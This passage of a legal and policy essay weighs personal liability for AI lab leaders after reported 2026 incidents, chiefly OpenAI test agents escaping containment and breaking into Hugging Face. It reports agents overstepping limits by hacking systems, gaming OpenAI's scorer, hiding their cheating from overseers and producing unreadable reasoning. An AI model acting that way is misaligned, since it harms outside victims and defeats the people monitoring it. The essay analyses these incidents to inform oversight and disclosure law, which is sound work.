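Anthropic's review is the disclosure most at risk from personal liability. If the law punished leaders only for what they knew, a leader would be safer not searching old records, and if he had no particular suspicion, he would not be wilfully blind. Even under the *Park* doctrine, he might gamble that nobody would find an old intrusion. A senior-manager regime could change this incentive by making a named executive responsible for reviewing the records, so that failing to review them would itself be a breach.

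Labs also keep quiet when their leaders face almost no personal threat. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed. The first six cases under the new framework came out less than two weeks later, so press attention may partly explain OpenAI's openness.

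### China's death ceilings

The best evidence that threatened officials hide bad news comes from China. Under a programme that began in 2004, each province had a limit on deaths for each category of accident. Exceeding a limit could hold back the promotion of the officials in charge.

*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. Officials can make roads and mines safer, but they cannot control the exact number of deaths. If a province's ceiling were 500, an accurate count would be about as likely to be 502 as 498. But in every category, the paper found far more totals just under the ceiling than just over it, which suggests that officials adjusted the totals to stay under it.

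Advocates of liability can use another of the study's results, that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives too. Some of that fall may be additional concealment, since it appears in the same reported figures, but a threat can make officials both more careful and less honest.

An AI lab could hide an incident much more easily than a province could hide a death, which leaves a body and a grieving family. The only trace of an agent's intrusion may be a few lines in records that the lab controls. On the other hand, the ceilings were an unusually crude threat because they punished officials for the total number of deaths, whatever the cause. A law that banned a lab's leader after ten escapes would likewise lead many labs to underreport escapes to stay below the limit, but the reasonable-steps test does not depend on a count.

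### Pilots who report themselves

American aviation did the opposite. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report such mistakes. Many distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports instead.

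NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation, but it will generally not fine or suspend him. He gets no protection for a crime, an accident or a deliberate breach, or if the FAA has found that he broke a rule in the previous five years. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

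A 2001 Danish law protected air traffic controllers and pilots who reported their mistakes, and made it an offence not to report. In the first year, controllers' reports of aircraft passing too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Controllers had probably been keeping most of these incidents to themselves, since the actual number had surely not tripled.

Collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, several American pilots used NASA's system to complain about the aircraft and its manuals. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. Lab staff may also lack one of the reasons pilots have for reporting a mistake, which is that a controller has often seen it on radar anyway.

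The protection also covers pilots and air traffic controllers, but not an airline's chief executive. It is therefore a good argument for shielding the engineer who first notices AI agents on the internet, but a weak one for shielding the executive who set the testing schedule.

### Uber's hidden breach

Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company over an earlier theft of drivers' data. He testified to the commission about Uber's security. In October 2016 hackers broke in using a similar method and downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

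Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the theft. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan and other staff tracked down the hackers, paid them $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as security research. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, that the hackers had signed. A year later he told Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had not downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi learned that they had, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

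A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, and a $50,000 fine, according to ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating*. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case on June 29, 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

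Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, and he would have faced little risk of prosecution if he had reported it. The case gives little support to critics who say personal liability encourages concealment, because the investigation he obstructed was aimed at Uber, so a threat to the company was enough to prompt a cover-up. It gives more support to their claim that blame falls on subordinates. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick, and the judge who sentenced Sullivan asked why.

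### The SolarWinds warnings

The case against Timothy Brown, the chief information security officer of SolarWinds, better supports critics of personal liability. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and the company in October 2023, after the Russian hack of its software. The Record reports that the SEC accused them of telling investors only about generic risks while knowing of specific weaknesses. Its evidence included Brown's own presentations, in which he had warned colleagues that the company's state of security left critical assets "very vulnerable".

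Security chiefs could easily conclude that Brown would have been safer if he had never written that down. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal assessments. The SEC did object specifically to the gap between what the company said privately and what it told investors, but a company can hardly publish a list of its weaknesses without helping hackers.

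In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including claims that he said relied on "hindsight and speculation". The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision to drop it as discretionary and not necessarily a reflection of the agency's position on other cases, so security chiefs got no ruling that their candid memos are safe.

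### What security chiefs did next

In a survey for the software company Splunk, 78 percent of security chiefs were concerned about their own liability, up from 56 percent a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier*. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) reports that the survey covered 650 security chiefs in July and August 2025, a few months before the SEC dropped its case.

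It is harder to tell whether they became more secretive. Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?* has the most relevant figures, from asking American security chiefs how they were protecting themselves, apart from insurance. A quarter were changing their employment contracts, 18 percent were consulting a personal lawyer, and 27 percent were leaving it to others, such as the legal department, to decide when a breach had officially occurred. Leaving that decision to others could be sensible, because reporting deadlines are a legal question, or it could be a way to delay the start of the deadline.

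A survey by Fastly, which sells internet security services, is just as ambiguous. Fortune (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents had changed their disclosure policies and added insurance to protect security staff from personal liability, but a changed policy could mean more disclosure or less.

In December 2024 the security firm BlackFog published a survey of 400 decision-makers in Britain and the United States. *Personal Liability Concerns Impact 70% of Cybersecurity Leaders* (2024) reports that about a third called the trend towards prosecuting individuals "no-win", because security leaders faced trouble at work if they reported failings and prosecution if they did not. But 47 percent of the British respondents said the trend had made senior management take security more seriously, according to SC Media UK's *Negative CISO Stories Reflect in Opinions of the Role*. This gives some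 support to advocates of personal liability, though security staff may want to believe that their managers are listening.

Most of these surveys come from firms that sell to security departments. They are good evidence of anxiety and self-protection but poor evidence of concealment, because none of the published answers measures how many incidents anyone hid.

### Careful people who turn down the job

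TechRadar's *Security leaders don't want to be held personally liable for attacks* reports that 15 percent of respondents to the BlackFog survey said the threat of prosecution was keeping them from taking a security chief's post. Nobody knows whether these are the people who worry most about what could go wrong, but if they are, employers will have to choose from bolder candidates. The figure may also be too high, because saying in a survey that one would refuse a job is much easier than refusing it.

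A lab founder with billions of dollars in shares and a strong belief in his mission is unlikely to resign because of a reporting duty. Candidates for posts such as head of security or head of safety evaluation are the most likely to turn the job down, because they would carry much of the risk without controlling the schedule. A law could make things worse if it frightened these people away and left the founder in place.

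Careful candidates can also use the threat of liability to bargain. Someone who may have to answer for an escaped agent can refuse the job unless the lab gives her the power to stop a test. This works best if the law requires executives only to take reasonable steps, because the power to stop tests won't reassure a careful person who could be punished despite taking every precaution.

### Prosecutors with other motives

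In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) wants lab leaders to face prison but does not trust the federal government to prosecute them. He expects that after a major incident Attorney General Todd Blanche would most likely start a case "in pursuit of a payoff" for dropping it. Baker puts his hopes in state prosecutors and civil suits.

Baker's fear has some basis, though he offers no example from the AI industry. In September 2025 President Trump publicly urged his attorney general to act against James Comey, the former FBI director, and prosecutors obtained an indictment within a week. A judge dismissed it that November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. A lab leader has more to offer a president than Comey did, since he controls a technology that the government wants to use.

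Enforcement can also change with the people in charge. The law firm Freshfields notes that early in Trump's second term the SEC still intended to take its remaining claims against SolarWinds to trial. The agency agreed to a settlement in principle in July 2025, got a new enforcement director in September and asked to dismiss the case two months later. Executives cannot plan around a rule when its enforcement depends on who is appointed.

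Politics can influence state prosecutors too. Voters elect the attorneys general of 43 states, including Florida and California, and a case against a famous chief executive attracts more attention than one against a company. But a state attorney general has less to bargain over with a lab than a president does, and because there are many attorneys general, no single official can protect a favoured leader from every case.

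### Making it safer to report than to hide

Lawmakers can reduce the risk that executives will hide problems by changing what they gain from doing so. Suppose a chief research officer carelessly approves a restart, an agent escapes, and the penalty is a six-month ban. If he hides the escape, the regulator has a one in five chance of finding out. If the ban is the same whether he reports the escape or is caught hiding it, hiding it reduces his expected ban from six months to about five weeks, so he hides it. The ban for concealment would have to exceed 30 months to make reporting the better choice for him. If prompt reporting halved his own ban to three months, a concealment ban of more than 15 months would be enough.

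The discount will make executives somewhat less careful, because they will expect a ban of three months rather than six. A legislature could instead leave the penalty for carelessness unchanged and rely on a heavy one for concealment, but this works only if concealment is reasonably likely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery were one in a hundred, the ban for concealment would have to last 50 years.

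The best evidence for rewarding confession comes from price-fixing cases. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised immunity to the first company that confessed to a cartel before an investigation began, and to its executives if they cooperated. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the policy raised the cartel detection rate by 62 percent and cut the rate at which new cartels formed by 59 percent. Prosecutors showed Uber similar leniency in 2022, when they agreed not to charge the company partly because its new managers had promptly disclosed a data breach.

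Cartel members confess because each fears that another will do so first. A lab that hides an escape has no partner who might confess, so the pressure to disclose it has to come from the lab's own staff. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17 percent of them and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, where a whistleblower can collect part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent.

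Most of the employees whom the researchers could identify said they had lost their jobs or been pushed aside for blowing the whistle. This supports paying whistleblowers at least as strongly as it supports protecting them. An engineer with millions of dollars in her employer's shares might need a very large reward to come forward. She would also need immunity for her own honest mistakes, like that given to Danish air traffic controllers.

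Candid internal warnings need protection as well, or lab staff will learn from the SolarWinds case not to put their concerns in writing. A law could prevent regulators from treating a written warning as proof against its author, while still allowing it as evidence against an executive who received and ignored it. Such a rule would at least make it safer for staff to write a warning than to stay silent, though no one has tested it on AI developers.

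An independent regulator is the usual answer to the fear of political prosecution, and pilots' distrust of the FAA suggests that people care who receives their reports. But a president can attack that independence, as Trump did in March 2025 when he dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, although the statute allowed dismissal only for cause. Requiring a court to confirm personal penalties, as Ireland does, would add a check by judges, whom a president can't dismiss.

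NASA's method of removing names from reports would not work well for AI. NASA receives 100,000 reports a year, so it is hard to guess which pilot wrote one. There are only a handful of AI labs, and almost anyone in the industry could guess which one had lost control of a thousand agents. The law would instead have to forbid prosecutors to use a prompt and honest report against the person who made it, but let them use it against anyone who had tried to stop the report.

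## Whether rules about subordinates reach the acts of AI agents

A lab's report of an escape will mostly describe what AI agents did, and an AI agent cannot commit a crime. Many of the rules that make leaders liable for other people's acts are written for cases where a human subordinate has done wrong, so they are hard to apply here.

Paul Ohm told the Senate that the accounts of the July break-in would read like an indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Suppose that 700 employees had used stolen passwords to get into Hugging Face's servers. Each would be guilty of hacking, because each would have known they had no permission. OpenAI would probably be guilty as their employer, and a manager who had encouraged them would be an accomplice. But if the 700 are AI agents, there is no hacker, so the company has no employee's crime to answer for, and a manager who encouraged them has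 no crime to be an accomplice to. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) likewise says that the break-in would be a crime if humans had done it, but that the question is more complex for agents.

Lawyers have suggested three ways to close the gap. A court could treat the agent as an employee, infer intent from how the company operates, or look for a human whose own conduct was wrong.

### Treating an agent as an employee

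Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would write Ohm's substitution into the law. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he proposes that courts treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's acts on the same terms as for a human employee's. He warns that companies can otherwise escape liability by replacing staff with software.

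OpenAI's agents would probably meet this legal test. The company built them and wanted the measurements the tests produced. It could switch them off, and did so within about a day of the alarm on July 19. Its lawyers might reply that the agents were no longer under its control once they had escaped, but failing to watch an employee does not end his employment.

Motive is a harder problem, because an employer is liable only for acts meant at least partly to benefit it. The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool OpenAI's own scorer. Liu reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators the agents also spent days trying to conceal their cheating. An employee who burgled an office to find out how his employer marks its exams would not be acting for the employer's benefit. But American courts apply this requirement loosely. In *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories*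 (1985), an appeals court upheld a company's conviction over records that a manager had falsified partly to advance his own career, because his career depended on how the company did. A court might well find that the agents acted partly for OpenAI's benefit, since they were trying to finish tasks it had given them.

Many crimes also require knowledge. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond their assignment, and a jury would find the same words damning in an employee's email. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, testified that researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that people could not fully understand. If courts relied on written reasoning to prove knowledge, a company would be less likely to be convicted if its model's reasoning was unreadable.

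Diamantis's proposal makes only the company liable. To make its leaders liable too, a legislature would also have to count an agent's act as a subordinate's crime under a rule like superior responsibility. Leaders would then have a great many subordinates. Painter put the number of agents in OpenAI's evaluation at about 10,000, so roughly 7 percent of them joined the attack. Anyone would expect a military commander to notice if 7 percent of his troops left camp to commit robbery, but no commander has to monitor troops who can carry out 17,000 actions in a weekend.

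### Inferring intent from how a company works

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* borrows the Australian idea of systems intentionality, which does not require any employee to be guilty. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, developed the idea for cases where a company does wrong but no individual seems to have intended it. She argues that a company shows its intentions through its systems, policies and habits. If a company keeps using a process that predictably produces a certain result, a court can infer that the company intends that result.

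An Australian case shows how this might work, and how it can also make an executive liable. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a college earned its fees through government loans to students. To avoid enrolling people who would never study, it telephoned applicants before enrolling them and withdrew inactive students before they owed anything. When enrolments fell in 2015, the college dropped both safeguards, and many people ended up with debts for courses they never took. The High Court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably. It also upheld the liability of Blake Wills, acting chief executive for part of the period, because he knew the relevant facts, and he did not also have to know that they amounted to unconscionable conduct.

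OpenAI also removed safeguards on purpose, but it did so to find out what its models could do, which is useful to the public as well as to OpenAI. It repaired the weaknesses it found in early July. A court could hardly infer that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. It could more easily infer recklessness, since the company kept running a system from which agents had already escaped.

This seems a better solution than Diamantis's, because nobody has to decide what an agent knew. It also gives prosecutors an offence by the company, which they need before they can accuse an officer of consenting to it. They would still have to prove what the officer knew, as the regulator did with Wills.

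### Looking for the human decision

The law has long dealt with harm done by things that can't be guilty. If a dog bites a child, the owner's liability depends on whether the owner knew the dog was dangerous and left the gate open, not on whether the dog meant to do it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes this approach to OpenAI. He told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). In his complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta said the people who create and operate the machines must accept responsibility, but so far his suit names only organisations.

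In *AI Gone Rogue*, Ballard Spahr lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) try the same approach with the federal hacking statute. They argue that a company could be reckless if it took a model built to find security flaws, disabled safeguards, and ran it with some connection to the outside world. They cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers in 1988. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and the appeals court held only that prosecutors did not have to prove he also meant to do damage. No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face's systems. Since even the statute's recklessness offence requires intentional access, the lawyers' theory works better as a proposal for a new law.

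Their practical advice, which may matter more, is that companies should record every decision to weaken a guardrail, including who approved it. A good record can help an executive who weighed the risk, and it would also let investigators identify who approved the decision. OpenAI's technical report contains very little information of this kind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees.

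Of the three repairs, this one suits leaders' liability best, because a person decides to approve a test without monitors or to restart one without knowing what went wrong. It will also still work if labs hand supervision to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo warned senators of companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". With fewer humans in between, the leader who set up the arrangement might be the only person whose decision a court could examine.

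### When nobody could have stopped the agents

The threat of prison can't prevent an escape that lab leaders have no way to stop. AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and researchers doubt that better security controls alone would be enough. LaCasse reports that witnesses at the September hearing mostly agreed that frontier systems will outgrow their developers' control. If they are right, imprisoning leaders for an escape would punish them for bad luck.

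The objection is strong against a rule that punishes leaders for every escape. In July the agents got out through a flaw nobody had known about, so no executive could have ordered staff to fix it. But leaders could decide whether to run the test, how many agents to use and who would watch them. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its automatic reviewer, run on records of the incident, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

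OpenAI could not have used all of these protections, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. But a monitor that only watches and alerts a human would not have invalidated the test. A law could reasonably require such a monitor even if containment is impossible.

Leaders can also decline to run a test, but that is not always safer. A lab that stopped testing how well its models hack might unknowingly release one that is good at hacking. If a law punished leaders for accidents in testing but not for careless releases, some would test less.

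### What leaders could have known

Whether a leader was careless in July depends on what had happened before and who had heard about it.

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An agent built by the security firm Horizon3.ai left its test network and began scanning other systems. | The firm |
| About December 2025 | The security firm Xbow forgot to switch on its guardrails in a test, and its agent broke into a system and stole credentials. | The firm, which announced it in July 2026 |
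| May 8, 2026 | An OpenAI agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet and failed. | Possibly nobody |
| May 26 | OpenAI agents reached the internet. | An internal team, at around that date |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about an evaluation. | Responders and on-call staff |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of a server in the research environment. | Responders; how much senior leaders heard is not public |
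| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion. | Everyone, but not that OpenAI's agents had done it |
| July 21 | OpenAI admitted its part. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. | Everyone |
| July 25 to 28 | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's own tests. | The institute, and the public by August 5 |
| Late July and August | Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their models. | Everyone |
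| October 22 | METR published an outside review that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. | Everyone |

The two oldest cases are weaker warnings than they look, because they don't show that any lab leader had heard of the problem. Horizon3.ai's chief executive described the 2019 escape to a reporter only after the Hugging Face break-in, in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported Xbow's escape the day after the company announced it. The cases do show that specialists had met the problem, so a lab could have learned of it by asking them.

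OpenAI's own warnings are much better evidence, but the staff who saw them had apparently not connected them even after the attack. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. This suggests that the people behind the message did not know whose agents were responsible.

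### The July break-in under the five views

No court, regulator or published investigation has found any individual at OpenAI at fault, so everything below about particular posts is hypothetical. It uses the posts in the sample responsibilities map and assumes their holders had the powers listed there.

| View | What must be proved | Public evidence so far | Post exposed (hypothetical) | Likely result |
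|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company only | OpenAI was careless and caused harm. | It ran the tests without its reasoning monitors and restarted them after an alert. | None | OpenAI pays, if somebody with a suitable claim sues. |
| Leaders who knew | A leader knew of the specific danger and allowed it. | Staff saw parts of it. Nothing shows that a senior leader understood it. | Chief information security officer | Nobody is liable. |
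| Leaders who failed to control | A subordinate committed a crime, and a leader with real control had reason to know and did too little. | Control is clear and there were warnings, but no human crime has emerged. | Chief research officer or chief information security officer | Nobody is liable, unless agents count as subordinates. |
| Leaders who held the authority | The company broke a rule, and the leader had the power to prevent it. | No court has found a breach. | Chief executive, general counsel or chief information security officer | Nobody is liable without a specific rule. With one, a conviction is likely. |
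| Leaders who failed a duty assigned in advance | The company broke a rule, and the named executive did not take reasonable steps. | Tests restarted before anyone understood the message board, and monitoring had gaps. | Chief research officer | A fine or a short ban, if such a law had existed. |

If only the company can be liable, the legal status of the agents hardly matters, because a negligence claim is about OpenAI's own care. It is hard to find someone to bring that claim. Hugging Face has not sued, and American courts often refuse damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, so it might have to show damage to its servers or data. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in September under California's computer-access law. It is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely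 without merit", Liu reports. Under strict liability, a victim could skip the argument about monitors and restarts.

A law that punished leaders only for what they knew would probably apply to nobody on the present evidence, since OpenAI says its response leaders did not know about the message board. But a jury could find the chief information security officer reckless if, hypothetically, an email showed that he had read in May that agents were on the internet and had then agreed to the restart without asking whether they could get out again. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents, so such evidence may yet appear if it exists.

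Superior responsibility fails because no subordinate has committed a crime. If a legislature adopted Diamantis's fiction and extended it to leaders, the case would become close. If the findings of July 5 were available to a hypothetical chief research officer, they would give him reason to know that something was wrong. He could cite the repairs in his defence, as Bemba cited his inquiries, but they would count for less because the security team had not understood the message board. Other parts of the doctrine fit agents badly. Forlini describes one agent that often coordinated the others' efforts to hide their cheating, so the closest thing to a field commander was software. A superior also cannot punish an agent. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, which prevents a repetition but is not a punishment.

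The *Park* doctrine would not require the AI agents or the staff to be guilty. The only thing missing is a rule that the company could have broken. If the sample rule on reporting escapes had been in force, a missed report in late May could have exposed the chief executive, the general counsel and the chief information security officer to liability, even if none of them had heard of the sighting. That would be harsh, which is a good reason to keep the penalty small.

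The reasonable-steps test comes closest to supporting a finding against an individual on the public facts, because a hypothetical chief research officer would have had to answer for the restart. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) would count against the company's precautions, since it found gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI was using on July 21. It would not prove that an executive had been careless, because specialists can find weaknesses that a competent manager would miss. A regulator would have to ask whether the officer ever had the monitoring tested and what he did about the results.

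### The second and third incident

Elimu Kajunju argues that a company cannot plead ignorance after several escapes, but whether this applies to a leader depends on what he could have read before he approved the test. Anthropic found its three intrusions in records of tests that ran before OpenAI's disclosure, so its leaders could not have learned from that disclosure in time.

The British tests ran from July 25 to 28, after OpenAI's admission. Agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The institute ran the tests, so any question about supervision would go to its managers rather than to Dario Amodei or Sam Altman.

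Later leaders can also use these figures to roughly estimate their risk. Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent. If every run carried that risk independently, a leader who approved ten similar runs would face a 57 percent chance of at least one with an unsanctioned action, and with 50 runs the chance would be almost 99 percent. Recklessness is still a more realistic charge than one that requires knowledge. The law counts practical certainty as knowledge, and 99 percent is close to that, but most unsanctioned actions are much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and courts seldom treat a statistical certainty as knowledge of a particular crime. For example, a builder who starts a long tunnel does not knowingly injure anyone, even though he can be almost sure that somebody will get hurt.

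Suppose another lab's agents break into a company in much the same way in December 2026. The victim could easily argue negligence, because the July incident was well known in the industry. A leader who had ignored the published reports would have had reason to know of the danger, though perhaps not of any weakness in his own lab. The *Park* doctrine would apply as before, because it never required knowledge. The reasonable-steps test would become stricter, because making repairs and restarting might have seemed ordinary in early July but would look careless five months later. A competent executive would also have read METR's review and asked whether his own monitoring had gaps.

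A third incident at the same lab would be worse for its leaders, because they would already have had reports about their own systems, as John Park had about his warehouses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models, so nobody running OpenAI could later claim not to have known what its agents might do.

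OpenAI's defence against California's suit may weaken over time for the same reason. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a fair point about what was normal in the industry in July, but for any later break-in it would be an admission that the danger was well known. If agents keep escaping from labs that have taken every known precaution, the leaders could still say that nobody knows how to contain the agents, but they would then have to explain why they kept running the tests.
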